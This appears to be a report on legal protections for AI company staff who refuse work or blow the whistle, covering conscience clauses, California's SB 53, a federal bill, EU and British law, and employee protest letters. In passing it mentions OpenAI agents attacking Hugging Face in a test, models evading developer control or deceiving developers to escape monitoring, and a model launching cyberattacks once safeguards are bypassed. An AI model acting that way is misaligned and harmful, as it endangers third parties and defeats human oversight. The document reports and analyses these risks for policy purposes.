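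| Church Amendments, from 1973 (United States) | Performing or assisting with an abortion or sterilisation, and some other health work and research | The employer, which risks federal funding if it retaliates | Covers only certain federally funded bodies and programmes |
| Labour code provisions for journalists, from 1935 (France) | Continuing to work for a publication whose character or direction has changed significantly | The publisher pays severance, and the journalist gives up the job | The change must threaten the journalist's honour, reputation or moral interests |
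| Workplace safety rule, 1973 (United States) | A task that would expose the worker to a real danger of death or serious injury | The employer loses the work, and the worker may lose pay for those hours | There must be too little time for an official inspection, and the worker must first seek a correction if possible |

British courts have interpreted "taking part" narrowly. In 1988 they rejected the claim of a medical secretary who would not type a letter referring a patient for an abortion. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who did not want to assign colleagues to abortions or supervise those performing them. It held that the law covers only hands-on participation. A similar rule for AI would let an engineer refuse to run the training of a model she objects to. It would probably not let a manager refuse to assign people to the project, or a programmer refuse to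 work on software the company uses to train all its models.

The Church Amendments are a closer precedent for AI than their connection with abortion suggests. In 1974 Congress extended them to research, so nobody has to assist with research funded by the federal health department if it would be contrary to their religious beliefs or moral convictions. A university scientist using AI on such a project may already have a right that Anthropic's staff lack. But this right can be hard to enforce. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse who said her hospital had forced her to assist with an abortion could not sue under the law herself, so she had to rely on the government to act.

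The French law compensates objectors who leave but does not protect their jobs. A journalist who leaves receives at least one month's pay for each year of service or part of a year, and an arbitration panel sets the amount for those with more than 15 years. The publisher can still change direction. In 2023, staff at *Le Journal du Dimanche* went on strike for about six weeks but failed to stop the owner from appointing an editor they opposed, and many of them left on negotiated terms.

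The American safety rule protects workers only from danger to themselves. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a case about two maintenance workers who refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. A researcher who thinks a model might kill everyone would be in danger herself if she were right, but courts are unlikely to consider that danger immediate enough for the rule to apply.

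### The ethics of professional refusal

Some philosophers think professionals should not have a right to refuse. Julian Savulescu argues in *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006) that doctors should generally provide care that is legal and beneficial, whatever their private values. When they refuse, patients must look elsewhere, and those who know least about the system may go without. He thinks people who aren't prepared to do what a job requires should choose a different one. Savulescu also asks why we should respect some moral beliefs and not others. An intensive care doctor might sincerely think that people over 70 have had their fair share of life, but few hospitals would let him refuse to treat them.

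In *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011), Mark Wicclair defends a limited right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. Making a health professional act against her deepest moral beliefs can damage her integrity and self-respect, so he thinks employers should accommodate her when they reasonably can. She must still treat patients in an emergency, and must not prevent them from finding care elsewhere or excessively burden colleagues. In earlier work, he gave more weight to objections based on medicine's own values than to purely personal ones.

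Savulescu's strongest argument, about access to care, mostly fails in AI research. Nobody is entitled to next year's model, and no one goes without treatment because a researcher declined to train it. Barth similarly says in her interview with Van Witsen that harm to third parties is less of a concern in technology than in health care. A more capable model might speed up medical research, so delay could still hurt patients, but the same is true when a company delays a model to test it. The exception is a safety researcher who refuses to test a model that the company is about to release anyway. Her refusal could endanger other people, much like a doctor's refusal in an emergency.

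His argument about choosing another job still applies. Someone who joins a pretraining team knows she will be making models more capable. If she refuses that work, it is fair to ask why her colleagues should do it while she keeps her salary. The argument is weaker if the company has changed since she joined, or if she has learned something about the danger that she could not have known when she joined.

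Moral objections are also hard to tell from ordinary preferences. A researcher who is bored with a project, or wants to join a more prestigious one, could claim that it troubles her conscience. Countries with military conscription have often dealt with this by requiring objectors to do another kind of service, sometimes for longer. An AI company could likewise offer objectors work that is just as demanding but less attractive. If the alternative is too unpleasant, however, sincere objectors will stay quiet too.

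Wicclair's argument about integrity doesn't depend on there being a patient, so it applies as well to AI research as to medicine. AI research lacks medicine's settled professional values, but a researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic could appeal to her employer's stated commitment to safety. His argument gives her a reason to refuse work she thinks is wrong, but no right to stop others from doing it. A conscience clause would therefore help a researcher who mainly wants to avoid complicity much more than one who mainly wants to slow AI development.

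### What a clause for AI research would need to define

A conscience clause for AI research would first have to specify what an employee may refuse. Permission to refuse anything harmful would cause many disputes, so it would be better to list particular acts. These might include removing a safeguard, skipping a promised safety test, adapting a model for a weapon, or training a model in a way that hides its reasoning. Employees and managers could usually agree on whether a task was on the list, and the objector would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

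Much AI work is hard to divide this way. Improvements to Gemini, for example, can help both hospitals and armies. Clear records of who works on which model would help, but shared software and basic research would remain a problem. A clause could follow the British courts and cover only hands-on work. This would exclude many people who feel responsible, but would be much easier to apply than a rule covering every indirect contribution. For people who object to a company's work as a whole, a French-style right to leave with compensation makes more sense than a right to refuse particular tasks.

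That right would need a triggering event, because otherwise anyone planning to leave could claim the money. The company might owe compensation if it weakened a published safety commitment or dropped a restriction on military use, as Google did in 2025. Coxon would have received nothing, since he had not accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. But employees who had relied on a promise would no longer bear the whole financial loss of leaving when the company abandoned it.

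An objector who stays at the company needs other work. Ortho offered Pierce a choice of projects at the same salary, but this did not protect her standing in the company. A conscience clause could promise work at the same level for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and require the company to prove that any dismissal or demotion in that period was not caused by the objection. It would also need an emergency exception, so that nobody could refuse work while a model was attacking another company's systems. A researcher on an H-1B visa would benefit much more from reassignment than from severance, because severance would not let her stay in the country.

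*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) warns that a threat of dismissal may be enough to silence someone with a mortgage or a family. For many AI researchers, the clause would also have to deal with unvested equity. The hypothetical researcher has $2.5m of it at month 18, vesting at about $83,000 a month. If a clause used the French formula and counted equity as pay, she would receive two months' worth, or about $167,000, and lose more than 90% of the $2.5m. Paying her the whole amount would remove the financial penalty for leaving, but it would also tempt people who wanted to leave for other reasons to claim a moral objection. A payment of about a year's vesting, or $1m in her case, seems a reasonable compromise, especially if it depended on an event that the employee could not bring about herself.

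A right to refuse might do little to stop the work itself, because the company would give it to someone else. Hospitals do the same, so the law there protects the objector without preventing the abortion. Refusals could still give managers useful information. They can easily replace one person in a team of 40 who will not train a model, but if 15 refuse, the project may have to wait, and the board ought to ask why they refused. A clause could require managers to report the number of refusals to the board without giving names.

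Companies could write most of these protections into their employment agreements without waiting for legislation, because the majority in *Pierce* left employees free to sue over a breach of an express term in their contract. Researchers in demand could negotiate for these terms, as Carlsmith did for his freedom to write, but junior staff would probably need a law or colleagues willing to bargain alongside them.

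## Whistleblower laws that cover AI company staff

American law is more likely to protect an employee who reports a concern to someone who can act on it than one who only refuses a task. But it usually protects her only if her employer has broken a law. As the "Right to Warn" signatories complained, this leaves out many of the dangers that AI staff fear most.

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud or aviation safety violations, but it has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI. The main protections for AI staff therefore come from California, a few other states, the European Union and Britain.

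### Dangers that break no law

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose routine safety test finds that its new model will plan and carry out cyberattacks if a user gets around the model's safeguards. The attacks could cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars of damage. The company wants to catch up with its rivals, so it adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency. When Bullock and Arnold wrote this in June 2025, it was unclear whether the company had broken any law, so the employee might have had no legal remedy if the company fired her.

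OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had seen the risk beforehand and warned the government.

Some laws avoid this problem by also protecting people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. One is the New York law that also protects employees who refuse dangerous work. It covers reports to a supervisor or a public body, but employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to the government. Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the exception among the states, but Illinois adopted a similar standard in 2025.

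Courts have some experience with this standard because it has long protected federal employees. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe, and she lost her job. An appeals court held in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011, though the harm she had warned of was far less serious than a catastrophe.

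An evaluator who finds that a model due for release next week will help plan cyberattacks has a good case on all three points. A general warning is harder to protect. Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone describes an extreme harm but does not identify a particular model or failure, so a judge could easily decide that it was not specific enough.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500m have further duties, including publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

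The new whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most safety evaluators should qualify. A pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon probably would not, although he could argue that anyone who trains a dangerous model has some responsibility for managing its risks.

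A covered employee may report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe this, but she does not have to be right. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1bn of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

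- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The employee can report the danger before anyone is hurt, but the harm she fears has to be very large. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage, far below $1bn, so they would qualify only if they could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so this part of the law would not protect an American Google employee who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Gemini.

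SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks may help more people. A large developer that releases a model without the tests it promised now breaks the law, whereas before it might have broken only its own policy. California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency or a manager. A pretraining researcher who learns that her company skipped a promised test can therefore report it under that statute, even if she is not a covered employee under SB 53.

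However, a company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After that, an employee who reports the lower standard is no longer reporting a violation. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The company in Bullock and Arnold's example might therefore now break the law by misrepresenting its tests.

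Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators. If one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had warned an executive of a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would probably have protected the warning, but it would not have protected the same warning to METR, an outside evaluator.

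### Proof, remedies and the late amendments

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision to punish her, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had reported nothing.

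This standard would help employees who are dismissed on a pretext. A company would struggle to meet the standard if it dismissed someone for using an unapproved app soon after she reported a danger, but took no action against colleagues who had used the same app. She would still need to obtain records showing that the company had treated them differently.

An employee who wins her case can recover damages and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up, and an appeal by the company does not by itself suspend the order.

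Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers receive the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them. Anonymity may offer little protection on a small team, though, because if only four people saw a test result, the company can easily guess who complained about it.

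Legislators narrowed the bill shortly before they passed it. Their changes included removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, cutting the maximum penalty from $10m to $1m, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and limiting some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who is eligible and weakening safeguards.

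The law made broken safety promises reportable and gave safety staff a favourable standard of proof, so "illusion" is too strong a word for it as a whole. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights. But the critics are right that it leaves out many of the people who build the models. It protects a covered employee who reports a danger that isn't illegal, but not a colleague in pretraining who reports it on the same evidence.

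### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their jobs. If it had been law, Coxon could have used it both while he was at Anthropic and after he left.

The bill would protect employees who report an AI security vulnerability or an AI violation. An AI security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The employee would need a reasonable belief that what she reported fell into one of these categories, but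 would not have to predict 50 casualties or $1bn of damage.

*S. 1792* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect AI company staff who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or Congress. It would also protect reports inside the company, but not to the press. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, harass or blacklist someone for a protected report, and the protection would continue after the person left the company. The ban on blacklisting would be particularly useful in an industry with so few employers. A company that excluded a former employee from share sales because she had talked to Congress might also violate the bill's terms.

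The bill appears to use the same two-step standard of proof as SB 53 and most of Congress's recent whistleblower laws. An employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department took too long. If she won, she could get her job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that she would have six years to bring a claim.

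Bullock and Arnold point out that under the bill, these rights "may not be waived or altered by any contract". This would have stopped OpenAI from using its old exit agreement to prevent reports to the government, though a company could probably still restrict other criticism. The bill would also stop companies from requiring employees to agree in advance to private arbitration, in which a paid arbitrator decides the dispute and the public may never hear about it. SB 53 has no such ban, and federal arbitration law would probably override one if California passed it.

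The bill has plenty of support but has made little progress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a letter in which 22 groups asked for support from the chair of the Senate's health and labour committee, which is responsible for the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried and failed to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. Legal 500 does not name anyone who objected, and the bill was still pending on 5 November.

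In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers were still negotiating that bill at the start of December, and many wanted to use it to restrict chip exports. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

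If none of these bills passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will lose his committee chair. Democrats may still pursue the idea, since they have backed it from the beginning and say they want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new federal law could weaken state protections, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. One bill under discussion, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly override only state AI laws that are less strict.

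### The European Union and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If a person shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

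The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though both advised on it. Legal protection for people who reported breaches of the AI Act did not start until about eight months after the channel opened, so until then they had to rely mainly on anonymity.

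The directive, like most American laws, protects reports of lawbreaking. But the AI Act makes more conduct unlawful than American law does. Developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include loss of control, and the Act presumes that a model poses such risks once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A researcher who thinks her company is ignoring a serious danger may therefore be able to report a breach in Europe even if she could not identify one in the United States.

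However, an employee's legal protection depends on where she works. An Anthropic employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report about a model the company sells in Europe, but she would probably struggle to use European law to challenge her dismissal in California. An employee in Paris or Dublin would have a much better chance.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 can protect a worker even if no one has broken the law. She qualifies if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger. British tribunals have interpreted "likely" in this law to mean more probable than not. A worker who puts the chance of disaster at 10% could still meet this test, because people can be in danger without being likely to die, as they would be on a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing.

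British workers can most easily get protection by reporting a concern to their employer or to a regulator on an official list. Britain has no general AI regulator, so a Google DeepMind researcher may find it hard to know which regulator to tell. If she goes to a journalist, she must reasonably believe her claims are substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be acting reasonably overall. She must also normally have raised the matter with her employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Some of these conditions don't apply when the wrongdoing or danger is exceptionally serious.

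In Britain, a contract cannot stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and compensation for dismissing someone who makes one has no fixed limit. A worker who applies within seven days of her dismissal may also get her pay restored until the full hearing. But a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, so an employee who revealed official secrets about Google's military work could not rely on this law.

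### Three disclosures under these laws

Suppose a safety evaluator tells the authorities that her company has broken its published framework. A pretraining researcher tells them about a danger that breaks no specific rule. A London employee, who has already complained to his manager, tells a journalist about the same danger. Suppose also that the evaluator and the researcher work where each law in the table applies, and that they report to authorities covered by that law.

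| Law | Evaluator reports a broken framework | Pretraining researcher reports a lawful danger | London employee tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general law | Protected | Probably not protected: she is unlikely to be a covered employee, and the general law requires a violation | Not protected |
| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Protected if the breach leaves a substantial and specific danger unaddressed | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
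| New York and Illinois general laws | Probably protected, if she reasonably believes the breach is unlawful or dangerous | Probably protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Not protected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Protected if she reasonably believes the breach also violates the AI Act | Not protected unless she reasonably believes it violates the AI Act after all | Does not apply in London; within the EU, protected only if official reporting has failed or the case is urgent |
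| Britain | Protected if she reasonably believes the breach is unlawful or endangers someone | Protected if people are likely to be in danger | Possibly protected, if he meets the conditions for going to the press |

Under the federal bill, the evaluator would need to explain why her company's breach of its published framework was dangerous, because the breach violates California law but not federal law. This should not be hard if the company skipped a test of how well a model could help make a weapon, but if it published a report two weeks late, she would be better off with SB 53.

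The pretraining researcher would benefit most from the federal bill. In California she currently has to identify a broken rule, and she may not find one if her objection is that nobody should be building superintelligence. The bill would let her report the danger without identifying a broken rule, but she would still have to be specific.

None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who goes to the press. Ganz and Koch do not recommend changing this because, they say, protection for public disclosures has no precedent in the United States. They seem to mean private companies, since Chambers, whose disclosure to a newspaper was protected, was a federal employee. A Californian researcher whose manager and attorney general both ignored her would have no clear right to go public, which the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted companies to allow.

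### Contractors, evaluators and reports made as part of the job

California excluded many of the outsiders whom companies hire to attack their models and find weaknesses when it removed contractors from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that auditors lost protection too. The federal bill would cover independent contractors, but the staff of a nonprofit such as METR usually work for the nonprofit rather than the AI company, so it is unclear whether the bill would protect them if the AI company retaliated. Ganz and Koch recommend covering organisations that assess critical risks and their staff.

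An AI company can also retaliate by refusing to renew the nonprofit's access to its models. The nonprofit would then have to prove that the company acted because of a report and not because it had found a cheaper or more convenient evaluator.

Safety staff have a different problem because reporting danger is their job. An employer may argue that an evaluator who sends a worrying test result to her manager is doing ordinary work, not blowing the whistle. Lawyers call this kind of report "duty speech", and not all American states protect it. California's general statute does so explicitly. SB 53 could have settled the question by doing the same, but it does not mention duty speech. Even so, the employer's argument would be weak under SB 53, because the law protects reports to a manager by people whose job is to assess risk, and it would make little sense to exclude the reports they make most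 often.

### Equity, visas and rewards

An employee who wins her case may still lose money if the court leaves her equity out of back pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose a case under the federal bill took two years and the engineer earned nothing in that time. Double back pay would be about $2.2m with equity and $960,000 to $1.25m without it.

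Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let employees recover lost equity in some form, but they want the law to make this explicit. Legislators should also specify which share price to use. Over the next two years, the hypothetical researcher dismissed at month 18 would have received stock worth $2m at its grant price, or $4m if the price had doubled. Getting her job back would help her get the remaining shares, though many people would not want to return to a company they had just sued.

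A foreign researcher fired for whistleblowing may have to leave the country long before she wins her case, because an H-1B holder can normally stay only 60 days after losing a job and few retaliation cases finish that quickly. In California she could ask a judge to reinstate her temporarily, which might preserve her visa if the order came soon enough. Ganz and Koch recommend letting whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily when there is reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour they disclosed occurred. Only the federal government can grant that permission, so California could not fix the problem by amending SB 53.

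None of the AI laws described here pays whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the main American reward scheme that could apply. It pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to more than $1m in sanctions. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had paid over $2.2bn to more than 444 people since 2012. That averages about $5m each, twice the hypothetical researcher's unvested equity, although a few very large awards probably raise the average a good deal.

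Securities whistleblower laws would cover an AI researcher only if her company had broken securities law, for example by lying to investors about its safety tests. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought its American staff under one of these laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders. Investors may not care about every safety failure, but they would probably care if a company had concealed one serious enough to bring a government investigation.

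Legal 500 also mentions the False Claims Act, which could apply if a company committed fraud when selling AI to the government. Neither law would reward someone for reporting a danger that the company had already disclosed to investors, as Anthropic did in its prospectus.

### The companies' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, asked legislators to change SB 53 before it passed. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they argued that existing whistleblower law covered AI and that a special law for one industry would cause confusion. They also thought that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective, because experts may disagree about what is risky in research, and companies and employees need a clear line.

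The groups are right that the standard leaves room for disagreement. But an employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, and courts have applied similar language to federal employees for many years. A rule that protected only reports of illegality would be clearer but would exclude most of what AI researchers fear. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud, so it would not have filled this gap, although the groups claimed that it protects people who report safety violations or dangers to the public.

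Trade secrets are a more serious concern. The trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the confidential risk summaries that SB 53 makes companies send to the state. A whistleblower's report could contain equally sensitive information, such as how to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar arguments in their lobbying.

The law limits the risk of leaks. It protects only reports made to officials or to certain people inside the company. Whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets and national security before passing a report to another part of government. A leak is still possible, but a report to the attorney general is much less likely to reach a competitor than a newspaper article.

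An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may still worry that the company will sue her over the secrets in her report. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 prevents companies from using contracts to block covered employees' reports, and the federal bill would do something similar for everyone it covers. Ganz and Koch propose going further by giving whistleblowers explicit immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures.

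### What happens after a report

If someone reports that a company broke its framework, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1m per violation, though this is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Ganz and Koch suggest basing fines for retaliation on revenue instead. If the report concerns a danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 doesn't let him stop the company from training or releasing the model. He can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, or look for another law to use, as he did when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

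Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical experts, because an official who cannot interpret a test result may not see why it matters. They also recommend deadlines. The EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and normally to give feedback within three months. SB 53 requires large companies to give monthly updates on internal reports, but sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply.

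It is too early to know how often employees use these protections. Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymous annual summary of the covered employees' reports he has reviewed. No comparable figures seem to be available for the EU's AI Office. Since both channels are confidential, an employee could have reported a serious problem and got it fixed without the public hearing about it.

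Even the California figures will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that companies behaved well, that employees were afraid to report, or that they didn't know about the law. The figures would also leave out people who used only their company's internal channel, and pretraining researchers who reported under the general statute. They would be more informative alongside AIWI's survey of what stops employees from raising concerns.

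## The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and the proposal to organise AI researchers

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter to the US government. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In November the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that researchers go further and organise as workers, so that they could bargain with AI companies and strike if necessary.

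### What the signatories asked for

The signatories wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", and that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they did not specify what the tools would be. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. Some reports made the request sound stronger than it was. Gold (2026) wrote in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had "urged the US government to slow the pace" of AI development.

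The letter probably drew more signatures because it was vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and did not spell out the threat to human survival. An employee could therefore sign even if she thought a slowdown was premature or doubted that AI would kill anyone.

The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The letter names signatories' employers but gives no totals by company. The table covers the first 20 names, and because most of these are senior people, they can't be used to infer how the rest are split by company.

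| Employer | Among the first 20 names | Best-known signatories | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Dario Amodei and four other co-founders | Endorsed the letter |
| Google, including DeepMind | 4 | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer | No immediate comment |
| OpenAI | 3 | Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead its research | Endorsed the letter |
| Meta | 3 | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | Declined to comment |
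| Others | 2 | John Schulman of Thinking Machines | None reported |

OpenAI endorsed the letter cautiously, saying that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI development, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic said its own research, published in June, had already pointed to the need for such tools, so the letter did not change the company's position. Sam Altman said in a podcast interview the same day that companies might have to slow down. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month, which is a likelier reason for his remark than a letter that had only just appeared.

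### How numbers protect signatories

Each researcher risks less by signing a protest letter when many others sign, because a company that could easily fire five critics would cripple itself by firing 500. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is willing to lose ten researchers to discourage a protest. If 20 people sign, each has a 50% chance of being fired, and the hypothetical researcher with $2.5m of unvested equity faces an expected loss of $1.25m. If 500 sign, her chance of being fired falls to 2% and her expected loss to $50,000.

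The first people to sign take the most risk, because they don't know how many will follow. Organisers can reduce this risk by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough. Small differences in people's willingness to sign early can also greatly change how many sign. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 in which one person will act alone, a second will act if one other has, a third if two others have, and so on. All 100 end up acting. But if the second person waits for two others instead, only the first acts, although the crowd's opinions have barely changed. A letter may therefore get few signatures even at a company where many people agree with it.

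Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Before the letter, an OpenAI researcher might have known that she and her friends were worried, but not that hundreds of people at rival companies were too.

At Anthropic, signing carried almost no risk because the chief executive had signed. An Anthropic employee's signature is therefore weak evidence that she would accept a personal loss to slow AI down. Google and Meta had not endorsed the letter, but their vice-presidents' signatures gave junior staff some protection. By comparison, six of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 stayed anonymous.

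Endorsing the letter also required little sacrifice from the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. A company in that position can safely support a joint slowdown because it doesn't have to change its own plans until its rivals agree.

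The signatures still made it harder for politicians to dismiss fear of automated AI research as a fringe view, and they gave anyone hoping to organise AI staff more than 1,000 names to start with. But letters probably have less effect the more of them there are. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that by September some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of how many they had signed.

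### Claims about researchers' influence

Curi reports that any deal AI companies make with the government or with one another now has to satisfy their top scientists too. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. OpenAI recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

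This complaint is somewhat better evidence than the researchers' own claims, because a person who resents their influence has less reason to flatter them. But a White House official told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner. Her sources also say that executives were responding to a public backlash and to safety incidents. Since some regulation seemed inevitable, the companies wanted to shape it. The companies might well have supported the same bills even if no researcher had spoken up.

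To show that staff changed a decision, we would need to know what management had planned and why it changed the plan. The closest example is Greg Brockman's political donation, but we know only that he cancelled it after criticism from researchers, not whether the criticism was the reason.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more confident. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he calls the record of pressure on these companies "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. He thinks the companies fear that staff will decide they are "the bad guys", making it harder to recruit and keep people. He is campaigning for more such pressure, so he has reason to emphasise its successes. The clearest demonstration of what AI staff can force a company to do came in 2023 and had little to do with safety.

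### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft unit under Altman and Brockman unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. Within five days Altman was set to return as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

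The staff were in an unusually strong position. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, so they could protest without giving up a salary. Their demand was simple, and the board could meet it quickly. Nearly everyone joined in, which made reprisals impractical. Business Insider later reported, however, that some people had felt pressure from colleagues to sign.

They also had money at stake, because employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86bn, and without Altman the sale was in doubt. Many were probably sincerely angry that the board had dismissed him with so little explanation. We can't separate the two motives, because both gave them a reason to sign.

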